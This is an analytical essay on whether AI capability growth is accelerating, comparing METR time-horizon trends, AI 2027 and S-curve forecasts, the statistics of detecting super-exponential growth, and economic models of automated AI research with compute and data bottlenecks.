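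The forecast gave two main reasons for expecting acceleration. The first, which METR also accepts, was that sufficiently capable AI would have an infinite time horizon. The second was that long projects draw on a common set of skills, such as making plans, splitting up work and noticing mistakes. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks takes a lot of new specialized knowledge, but going from a thousand-year project to a two-thousand-year project should mostly take more of the same planning skills, so it ought to be easier.

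Hilton did not believe in general skills that let people complete projects of any length. Even if one accepts the first argument's premise, it shows only that growth must become super-exponential at some point before AI surpasses people at everything, and growth could stay exponential until shortly before then. METR warned that the later model from the *AI 2027* team is highly sensitive to how super-exponential the growth is, and that there is little data on this. One reader who set that model to plain exponential growth found that its "automated coder", an AI that can take over programming, did not arrive until 2042.

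titotal's objections were more about evidence. Many curves fit the past, the recent speed-up could have been a blip or a new exponential, and the forecasting model gave implausible results when run backwards. The last complaint exposed a bug in how the model calculated the speed-up of AI research. Fixing that bug moved the forecast back by about nine months. After corrections for other critics' points and some improvements of their own, Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. A median that moves by more than two years under criticism was not a precise forecast, although 30% is still a lot for an event of that size.

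The two sides disagreed less about the data than the tone of the debate suggested. Lifland mostly agreed with Hilton that METR's past results provide little evidence of super-exponential growth, but gave more weight to the conceptual arguments. Lifland also guessed that the effect would become substantial only for tasks that take people weeks or months. The longest measured horizon is 27 hours, less than four working days, so measurements have not yet reached the range where this theory makes its main prediction.

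AI progress has fallen short of one super-exponential curve from *AI 2027*. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that its time horizon at 80% reliability was 25 minutes, up from a previous record of 20. A commenter pointed out that the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of that year. In early 2026, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was a little over an hour, nearly two doublings short. This is evidence against that particular curve, but only weak evidence against super-exponential growth in general, since a gentler curve would have been consistent with these results.

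Naam argues that the miss has since become enormous. At 80% reliability, the scenario's horizons are 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 114 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap probably comes from comparing benchmarks with real work, because the same method also gives large gaps for extrapolations of METR's chart. Naam's reconstruction from ECI scores puts the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, but METR's own measurement in November reached 27 hours only at 50% reliability, a much easier standard. Converting ECI scores to horizons therefore seems to overstate what models achieve even on METR's benchmark.

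### The S-curve that came too early

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania predicted instead that growth in AI time horizons would level off. Their S-curve, fitted to 15 record-setting models, reached half its ceiling in June 2025. The best models at that time had horizons of about an hour and three quarters, so the implied ceiling was roughly three and a half hours.

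A model released before the paper came out had probably already exceeded the paper's ceiling. The data ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 19 November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 followed within days, and METR estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, though the interval included the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored about 12 hours. In May 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* put the paper first in its "hall of fame" of S-curves called too soon, ahead of official forecasts that growth in solar power was about to level off. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is nearly eight times the ceiling.

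The mistake came partly from how the fit measured error. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the horizons themselves and squared the errors, so missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10% adds about ten times as much to the total error as missing an early GPT-4's 5.4 minutes by 100%. The last few models therefore almost entirely determined the fitted curve. Over a few months, nearly any growth looks like a straight line, and so does the middle of an S-curve.

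On this measure, the S-curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair because each curve had been fitted to minimize a different kind of error. They also acknowledged that they had scored the curves on the same data they used to fit them. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said that later data should decide.

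Ge and colleagues' second model multiplies the ability of a basic language model by the benefit of reasoning, and gives each its own S-curve. The first curve passes its inflection point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. They calculated that this model and METR's exponential would give similar forecasts until about 3 July 2026 and then diverge, so later data could test the model. Four months after that date, METR found horizons still doubling every 3.6 months.

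The paper's theorem about products of S-curves also fits the record less well than it first seems to. It covers a simplified case in which all the technologies start out growing exponentially and level off one after another. Each time one levels off, its contribution to the overall growth rate disappears, so doubling times should get longer. METR found that they got shorter after 2023. The fitted model avoids this problem by adding reasoning only when reasoning models appear. In that model, a new invention raised the growth rate, so the forecast depends on whether another invention is coming.

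Astral Codex Ten suggests "Lindy's law" as a default for people who don't know how long a trend will last. Under this law, a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Rapid AI progress since 2019 would then have an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two. This is better than always assuming that a slowdown is about to come, but the result depends on the chosen start date. If the current trend began with reasoning models in late 2024, it was less than two years old in May 2026, and the same rule gives it at least an even chance of ending within another two years.

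### Which forecasts came closest

Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025 is a convenient starting point for a one-year test. Extending each of METR's January trends from there gives a forecast for November 2026. Cotra also published two forecasts for the end of that year, one in January with a median of 24 hours and another in March, after Claude Opus 4.6's result of about 12 hours.

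| Forecast | Horizon in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues' S-curve | About 3.5 hours |
| METR's trend since 2019 | 19 hours |
| Cotra, January | 24 hours (15 to 40) |
| METR's trend since 2023 | 37 hours |
| METR's trend since 2024 | 92 hours |
| Cotra, March | Over 100 hours |
| **METR's measurement, November** | **Up to 27 hours** |

The two more moderate exponentials came within 40% of the measurement, one too low and one too high. Cotra's January forecast was the closest, and the revision was much less accurate. The revision relied heavily on one very uncertain result, though it looked sensible at the time.

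Because the tasks changed, this scoring is less exact than it looks in the table. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months on the way to 27 hours, the best model a year earlier should have had a horizon of 2.7 hours, about half what METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5. The same models may have shorter horizons on the new tasks. If so, the faster forecasts were less wrong than they appear, and Cotra's March guess, which concerned tasks like those in the old suite, could still have been too high, but by a smaller factor. To settle this, METR would have to score more of the same models on both sets of tasks.

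METR's exponential curve has had the right shape so far, but its original seven-month doubling time was too long. Extending that rate from the one-hour horizon of early 2025 gives about 9 hours for November 2026. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that the pace would pick up, though its critics were right that a faster pace would not show that doubling times were still shrinking. Both of Ge and colleagues' curves failed, but their warning about what happens when new inventions stop arriving still stands.

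### How to avoid seeing acceleration that isn't there

The choice of starting date can shorten a doubling time by more than a third. On METR's January tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4o, released 14 months later, reached only about 5. A line from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of about 150 days, while a line from GPT-4o gives about 93, because it leaves out that slow year and keeps the rapid catch-up that followed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) got doubling times of 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer record, and cautiously concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before. Anyone who quotes only the most recent figure should explain the choice of starting date. It is safer to report results for several starting dates, or to use a fitting procedure that chooses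 the break and penalizes the extra complexity.

A chart that includes only record-setting models has another bias. A model is more likely to set a record if its score happens to come out too high, and more releases mean more chances for this to happen. Suppose every model in a given period has the same true horizon, and a typical measurement is off by a factor of 1.5. The highest-scoring of two models will appear about 25% better than it is, and the highest-scoring of ten almost 90% better. If companies moved from two releases per period to ten, the record would rise by nearly half without any progress. Epoch AI therefore prepared its data in four ways, including one that used only the main numbered models from three companies and one that smoothed out the frequency of releases. The speed-up appeared in all four versions, so it is unlikely that faster releases created it.

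A single increase in the growth rate is easy to mistake for continuing acceleration. METR's January doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days look like a curve that keeps getting steeper, but one increase can produce a similar pattern. Suppose horizons doubled every 7 months until the end of 2023 and every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025. The average doubling time would be 5.4 months counting from 2019, 4.2 months from 2023 and 3.5 months from 2024. These averages fall only because each later start includes less of the slow period.

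Super-exponential growth requires the pace to rise again after the break. The best candidate for a second rise comes from a single company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on access to the company's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes its main result as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Most of that earlier period falls in the era of reasoning models, so this would be a second acceleration. Mowshowitz considers it several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, which would be a notable success for a scenario whose time horizons were too long.

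The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the published graph with different selections of models and found that it was also matched well by a jump with Anthropic's large Mythos models followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, but not by a jump alone. Progress at Anthropic may therefore have accelerated a second time, though by less than the headline figure, and METR's time horizons for public models do not yet show this.

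## Work out how much data it takes to tell the curves apart

If AI progress keeps accelerating, the time horizons of public models should eventually show it. How long that takes depends on how fast the rival curves separate and how large the measurement errors are.

### Three projections from 27 hours

The table extends the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 in three ways. In the first, progress slows to the seven-month doubling time of METR's original estimate. In the second, the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months. In the third, the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite at month 36, in November 2029. All three are illustrations rather than forecasts.

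| Months from November 2026 | 7-month doublings | Constant 3.6-month doublings | Doublings that shrink by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 49 hours | 86 hours | 90 hours |
| 12 | 89 hours | 272 hours | 389 hours |
| 18 | 160 hours | 864 hours | 2,600 hours |
| 24 | 291 hours | 2,743 hours | 37,000 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 272 hours is about seven weeks of work and 37,000 hours is about 18 years.

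A single measurement is too rough to separate these curves early on. According to METR, the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction. The errors are larger for the best models because few tasks are hard enough for them. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that when METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra gave a 95% interval whose top was 5.5 times the estimate. The next table shows when the gap between each pair of curves exceeds errors of a factor of 2 and a factor of 5.5.

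| Pair of curves | Gap after 12 months | Gap after 24 months | Gap reaches a factor of 2 | Gap reaches a factor of 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-month and constant 3.6-month | 3.1 times | 9.4 times | Month 7 | Month 18 |
| 7-month and shrinking | 4.4 times | 128 times | Month 7 | Month 13 |
| Constant 3.6-month and shrinking | 1.4 times | 14 times | Month 15 | Month 21 |

So if errors stay near a factor of 2, a return to seven-month doublings should be visible by the summer of 2027. Telling constant doubling times from shrinking ones would take until early 2028, or until late summer 2028 if the errors are as large as they were for Claude Opus 4.6.

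### Why the real test is harder

Those dates are too optimistic because they assume that the only alternative to continuing acceleration is a doubling time of exactly 3.6 months. A sceptic could also argue that progress sped up once more and then kept a constant doubling time. An exponential that doubles every 2.3 months stays within a factor of 1.7 of the curve whose doubling time shrinks for the whole two years, even though that curve rises more than a thousandfold.

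Repeated measurements help because random errors partly cancel out. Suppose an evaluator tests a new leading model every two months, and each result has an independent error whose 95% interval is a factor of 2 either way. The evaluator accepts a 5% chance of detecting acceleration when there is none and a 5% chance of missing real acceleration. Telling the shrinking curve from the best-fitting exponential would then take 13 measurements over about two years. To do it in one year with seven measurements, the evaluator would have to cut the error from a factor of 2 to about 8%.

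In practice the errors aren't independent, because the models mostly attempt the same tasks. Shared errors are most misleading when they change with task length. Suppose that beyond 30 hours, each doubling of task length adds only half as much difficulty for AI systems as it did before. The horizons of systems improving at a constant pace would then double every 1.8 months instead of every 3.6, which would look like acceleration. This is a realistic worry, because Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch among much shorter tasks.

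The formula that turns test results into horizons adds another error. METR notes that the formula is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks, which tends to make the fitted curve too shallow. That raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one.

Longer tasks would solve some of these problems, but in March 2026 METR had none over 30 hours. A 2,743-hour task would also take one person about 16 months of full-time work. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow about twentyfold in that time, and the task would be too easy for the newest models before anyone had measured how long it takes a person.

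Old models can also become unavailable. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly for this reason. Keeping a few old models available for testing would make future bends in the curve much easier to interpret.

### How early an ideal observer could decide

Li and colleagues asked how soon somebody could detect acceleration under very favourable conditions. In their model, progress consists of separate improvements, which they call ideas. Each idea raises capability by the same percentage, and the wait for the next one is random. Ideas arrive at a constant average rate if progress is steadily exponential, but if it is accelerating, each doubling of capability raises that rate by 31%, which corresponds to an m of 1.39.

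The observer watches a fixed number of ideas arrive and then decides once which kind of progress produced them. The chance of a wrong answer must be at most 5%, whichever kind it is. Li and colleagues calculated the smallest number of ideas that meets this limit, and how much time would then be left before the model's singularity if progress was accelerating. They set the starting pace to roughly one doubling every 4.5 months.

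| Size of each idea | Ideas needed | Growth in capability by then | Average time to decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6 times | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 17 times | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 512 times | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000 times | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

The observer needs more ideas when each one is small, but small ideas arrive so much more often that the observer can decide sooner. If each idea raises capability by 1%, the observer has 130 waits to compare and can recognize acceleration when ideas are arriving only about 65% faster than at the start. If each idea doubles capability, the observer has only nine waits. A few short waits could easily be luck, so the pace has to rise about elevenfold before luck becomes an implausible explanation.

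For small ideas, the number needed is approximately

n = 3.19/ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the amount that each idea adds to the natural logarithm of the arrival rate, about 0.0039 for 1% ideas. After k ideas, this logarithm has risen by kℓ, and the evidence from the next wait is proportional to the square of that rise. The total evidence from n waits is therefore proportional to ℓ²n³. Making ideas eight times smaller quadruples the number needed, but they arrive eight times as often, so the decision takes about half as long.

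No real observer knows as much as this one, who sees every idea as soon as it arrives and knows the starting rate, the exact strength of any acceleration, and that it would have begun at the start of the record. If the starting rate is unknown, Li and colleagues expect the observer to need about 1.59 times as many ideas, though they haven't proved this. With 1% ideas, that would mean about 207 ideas, leaving roughly 7.5 months instead of 10. If the strength of the acceleration is unknown too, no fixed number of ideas is enough to detect every possible acceleration, because some would be too slight to notice. The observer would have to choose the weakest acceleration worth detecting. Someone who repeats the test after every idea also needs a stricter standard, since each test is another chance of a false alarm.

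Even counting ideas is difficult. Li and colleagues point out that the 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 formed 372 families of related results, so counting manuscripts instead of families nearly doubles the total. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error.

People outside AI companies mostly see finished models, each of which combines many smaller improvements. Company staff have a more detailed record, which is at least as good for telling the curves apart, so they could in principle recognize acceleration well before the public does.

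The months in the table are illustrations, as Li and colleagues call them, rather than forecasts. They depend on the assumed strength of the feedback and starting pace. They also assume that each idea speeds up research immediately, because with any fixed delay the model would never reach infinity.

The model also implies that forecasts of a singularity's date never become more precise relative to the time remaining, even if the observer knows that progress is accelerating and knows all the constants. If each idea doubles capability, the time left averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. The average and the range shrink together as the singularity approaches. To have a 95% chance of being ready in time, a response that takes twelve months would have to start while the expected doubling time was still at least 5.6 months.

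### What no finite record can prove

Ord makes the more general point that measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the form of the curve. The time until capability would reach infinity is the sum of the times it takes to climb from each level to the next, over infinitely many levels. Any real record covers only part of that climb, and that part takes a finite time whether or not a singularity lies ahead, so whether the total is finite depends on the part nobody has observed.

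Accelerating growth can therefore settle into an ordinary exponential, and exponential growth can later become hyperbolic. Ord gives the example of an intelligence measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the monthly growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, the measure grows approximately as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than any exponential but finite at every date. Yet the first three months look like the start of a hyperbola.

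Assuming a form for the curve doesn't always help either. Suppose capability A grows as dA/dt = kA^m and first doubles in 3.6 months. If m is 1.01, capability reaches infinity in about 43 years, and if m is 0.99, it never does. After twenty doublings, which multiply capability about a millionfold and take around six years in either case, the doubling time would be about 3.1 months in the first case and 4.1 months in the second. Researchers would need very steady measurements over those six years to tell the two cases apart.

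### What can still be tested

The question is still worth asking, because people mostly need to know how fast AI will improve over the next few years, and data can prove claims about that wrong. Few decisions depend on whether growth would actually reach infinity. Under any hyperbola, the doubling time falls in proportion to the time left before t*. Anyone who expects doubling times to shrink as they do in the first table should therefore expect a doubling time of 2.4 months in November 2027 and 1.2 months in November 2028. If it is still 3.6 months in late 2028, that forecast is wrong, although a hyperbola that rises more slowly could still fit the data.

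Claims about early singularities are much easier to test than claims about distant ones. If horizons double every 3.6 months now and t* is in 2045, the doubling time should still be about 3.2 months two years from now. Today's measurement errors could easily hide so small a change. A hyperbola with a date that far away gives almost no distinctive prediction about the shape of the curve this decade, so a good fit in 2028 would be weak evidence for it.

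The speed of progress also matters for safety, not only the shape of the curve. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human-only pace, even if the curve kept the same basic shape. In the first table, horizons grow at least tenfold within a year whether doubling times are constant or shrinking. A government that waited to learn which it faced would have to deal with most of the same first-year changes in the meantime.

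Researchers can also study the feedback loop directly. Ord suggests measuring elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of progress rises when capability rises by 1%. A value above 1 is evidence for an explosion and a value below 1 is evidence against it. This evidence is limited because elasticity can change as AI improves, so researchers should also check whether it is rising or falling.

They should also find out how far companies can cut the generation time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes. Ord proposes requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining, in which a model first learns from a huge amount of data, and for the reinforcement learning that follows. If generation times stopped falling while growth was still accelerating, that would be an early sign that the acceleration might not last.

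## Estimate whether AI-run research would keep accelerating

Ord's elasticity is the exponent m in the growth equation. Its most important value is the one it would have if AI systems did all the research that improves them. Nobody can measure that value yet because people still direct much of the work at AI companies, so economists estimate it from how much progress human researchers have made for their effort.

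### Ideas get harder to find

The standard model goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, the economist whose research equation Kremer tried. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI in this form:

dA/dt = E^λ · A^(1 − β)

A is the quality of AI software. Researchers usually measure it by efficiency, so A doubles if a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. E is research effort, which can be measured by the number of researchers.

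The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling it speeds up progress by only 41%, because some researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can produce.

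Ideas do get harder to find in practice. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues showed in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work as evidence that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors requires an ever larger research effort.

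Research effort still had high returns. Over those four decades or so, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of density. That ratio is the returns parameter r. In the model, A grows at a steady percentage rate only if λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A. A then grows λ/β times as fast as E, so r = λ/β. Chan and colleagues note that Bloom's measure of effort includes spending on equipment, and that r would be lower for labour alone.

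Chip progress did not explode, because better chips did not produce more chip designers. Suppose, though, that AI systems do all the research on AI software and the number of chips stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Putting E = kA into the equation gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1 + λ − β)

where k and c are constants. The exponent m is therefore 1 + λ − β. It is above 1, which makes growth hyperbolic, whenever λ is larger than β, and that is the same as r being above 1.

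### Three values of r

The table assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 1.23 times | The same | 0.76 times |
| Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | 36 months | 22.5 months | 14 months |
| Time for 10 doublings (1,024-fold) | 136 months | 45 months | 17 months |
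| Length of the tenth doubling | 29 months | 4.5 months | 11 days |
| Long run | Grows like t^3.3 | Exponential | Infinite at month 18.6 |

Even at r = 0.7 the software improves without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on the individual values of λ and β. If λ is 0.35 and β is 0.25, r is still 1.4, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, and progress becomes infinite in month 67 instead of month 18.6.

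The size of the initial jump also matters. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of text a language model produces) a day. If a researcher's working day is equivalent to 500,000 tokens, and expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems, that output matches 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a smaller workforce, in which 30 AI systems thinking at 30 times human speed replace each researcher. It assumes that this would speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Part of the evidence is a survey of only five researchers, whose direct estimates of the speed-up in AI progress as a whole ranged from 2 to 20 times.

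An eightfold jump would be dramatic even if r were only 0.7. Suppose software quality had been doubling every three months, as Forethought assumes. The next ten doublings would take 11 months instead of 30, after which the pace would return to normal. Software would become a thousand times as efficient in less than a year, even though progress was slowing the whole time. This would be merely fast growth, though people living through it could easily mistake it for an intelligence explosion.

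Companies might also use some of their AI workforce for other work, such as safety research. In the model that Li and colleagues analyse, setting aside a fixed share delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. To keep growth from becoming hyperbolic with r at 1.39, companies would have to cut the share left for improving software by about 18% every time software quality doubled.

### Where the estimates come from

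To estimate r, researchers compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued on this basis in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion was plausible. Their paper and Forethought's follow-up relied heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. After adjusting for compute bottlenecks and for AI systems becoming smarter, Forethought put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

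Forethought gives about a 60% probability that progress would accelerate after the initial jump. That number follows from the range chosen for r, 0.4 to 3.6. The model spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of r, and on that scale 58% of the range lies above 1, where progress accelerates.

Chan and colleagues use newer estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in November 2025. Ho and Whitfill inferred research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models from the papers published in each field. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. The whole 90% interval was above 1 only for language models (1.07 to 3.21). The intervals for the other two fields were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so those data are compatible with either acceleration or a burst that fades.

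Averaging the three fields gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and r = 1.39. Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, and that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. With the same inputs, Li and colleagues calculate that progress in the model becomes infinite at month 19.

A λ of 1.40 is strange because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although one would expect some of them to get in one another's way. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) assumes that λ is at most 1. When effort and software quality have both grown steadily, the data constrain the ratio of λ to β much more tightly than either value alone. A λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01 fits steady growth no better than a λ of 1 with a β of 0.72. Both pairs give r = 1.39, but the tenfold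 speed-up takes 23 months with the second pair, compared with 17 with the first.

The estimates are also less independent than they look. Davidson and Eth co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, which has 22 authors, and Whitfill co-wrote the one by Cunningham and colleagues. A small group of people has produced most of this literature from a few overlapping datasets, so agreement between papers adds little evidence.

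### How the data could mislead

Modest errors in the growth rates can move r across the threshold. Suppose software efficiency doubled seven times while the number of researchers doubled five times, which gives r = 1.4. If two of the seven doublings came from larger computers, r is 1. If all seven came from software research, but researchers in neighbouring fields also contributed and the whole group doubled only four times, r is 1.75.

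Both errors are plausible. Compute grew quickly throughout the period, and some software advances pay off only at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which improves performance much more when training compute is high than when it is low. With a fixed stock of chips, r could therefore be lower than the historical estimates. Ideas also spread between fields. Transformers use shortcuts between layers that computer-vision researchers had popularized, but a count of language papers leaves those researchers out. The omission would not affect r if the number of vision researchers had grown at the same rate as the number of language researchers, since r depends only on growth rates.

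Researchers mostly have an average growth rate for software progress instead of yearly figures, and most estimates ignore improvements made after pretraining or in the tools that surround a model. Counting those improvements would raise r. Existing estimates also measure how efficiently developers train models, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can deploy depends on how efficiently the finished models run. Chan and colleagues assume that gains in training efficiency increase the effective number of researchers proportionally, and they call this assumption "potentially questionable".

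Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on compute, whose growth rates imply an r of about 0.96. This measure has the opposite fault of ignoring academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so the true value of r may be higher. Still, a reasonable change of input data moved the estimate from above 1 to just below it.

The starting pace is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, though they add that a fuller measure would include other abilities. Their figure means training efficiency doubled about every nine months, half the pace that Chan and colleagues assume. If progress started at that slower pace, the tenfold speed-up would take almost three years, even with r at 1.39.

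All these estimates also apply the model far outside the conditions in which economists have tested it. Those tests involved growth of a few percent a year, whereas automation could multiply the research workforce a thousandfold at once. The equation implies that unlimited labour would produce unlimited progress immediately, but even an unlimited number of researchers would have to solve some problems in sequence.

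### Whether thinking can replace computing

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, which need chips. If the chip supply is fixed, a growing AI workforce may end up waiting for chips.

Whitfill and Wu show that the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. When the price of compute halves relative to researchers' wages, a cost-minimizing company uses 2^σ times as much compute per researcher. The table gives their conditions in terms of λ and β, with γ as the weight of compute in research.

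| How easily labour replaces compute | Condition for lasting acceleration | Result if r = 1.39 and γ = ⅔ |
|---|---|---|
| Easily (σ above 1) | r above 1 | Accelerates |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | (1 − γ)r above 1 | Slows, because (1 − γ)r is 0.46 |
| Poorly (σ below 1) | β below 0, so that ideas get easier to find | Slows |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58, which means that if compute's relative price halved, companies would use six times as much of it per researcher. On this estimate, AI researchers could largely make up for a fixed supply of chips by choosing and designing experiments better.

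The second calculation assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Each such experiment has needed more compute as models have grown, and σ was estimated at −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

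Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu took one reported figure for how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, one part for research to every three for training, and applied it to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant by assumption, which could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate has a different problem. Accounting for the size of training runs changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first calculation were correct.

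In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) studied individual algorithms and reported that the improvements that helped most at large scale took the most compute to find and test. This supports the second calculation, since a company with plenty of AI researchers but few spare chips might find mainly the less valuable ideas.

People who expect an explosion can point out that researchers already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this ability affects whether acceleration lasts only if it keeps improving. A fixed ability makes no difference, even if the experiments are a thousand times smaller than the real training runs. Those who expect an explosion also argue that compute per researcher has already changed by several factors of ten without either compute or researchers becoming a hard bottleneck. This is a good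 argument against a bottleneck in raw compute, but a weaker one against a shortage of frontier-sized experiments.

The middle row of the table may be the most realistic, and it is unfavourable to an explosion. Ho and Whitfill estimated that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending at leading companies. Under that assumption, all three of their central estimates fall below 1 after the correction. Forethought also uses the middle case but arrives at a median of 1.2, partly because it counts AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how much more a smarter researcher contributes, and there is very little data on that.

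A bottleneck that prevents infinite growth can still allow a large speed-up. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83 (bottom row of the table). At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI systems would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold. This limit is very sensitive to σ. If compute and labour start with equal weight, it is 32-fold at σ = 0.83 but twofold at σ = 0.5. Ruling out a sudden burst because of compute bottlenecks therefore requires a much lower σ than ruling out a singularity.

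Data could be another bottleneck. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Models can generate their own training material where answers are easy to check, and in AI research they can test whether a change helped. In biology, much of the feedback has to come from real-world experiments, which are slower and more expensive.

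### Adding chips and money to the loop

So far the calculations have held compute fixed, but AI could also help design better chips and earn the money to buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network in which progress in one sector raises productivity in others, and higher economic output pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

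Automating both software and hardware research could make growth accelerate even if automating either one alone would not. As a simplified example, suppose a doubling of research effort leads to 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of computing power. If AI automated only software research, progress would speed up and then slow down. If AI did the research in both sectors, and the size of its workforce depended on software efficiency multiplied by computing power, each doubling of the workforce would lead to 1.2 further doublings, so growth would accelerate.

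Davidson and colleagues simulated automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Their model, based on trends in AI progress, reached a singularity within six years. They also found that this result holds even if some tasks resist automation, as long as automation of the other tasks advances fast enough.

Much of the argument depends on that last condition. Chan and colleagues, who cite this result, say that there is no empirical data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold back progress. The six years are also the time an equation takes to reach infinity, just as Roodman's 2047 is the date when his equation does. The figure therefore shows that a modest amount of automation outside software can matter a great deal in the model, but it is a poor basis for a calendar forecast, especially since new chip factories take years to build.

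### The strength of the loop today

AI can speed up AI research long before it fully automates it, so the same model also gives a threshold for partial automation. Cunningham and colleagues add two effects of better software on further progress. The direct effect is close to zero when β is about 1, because ideas get harder to find about as fast as knowledge accumulates. The indirect effect comes from better software making AI systems more capable and so more useful to researchers. Progress keeps accelerating, without more people or chips, if the two effects add up to an elasticity above 1.

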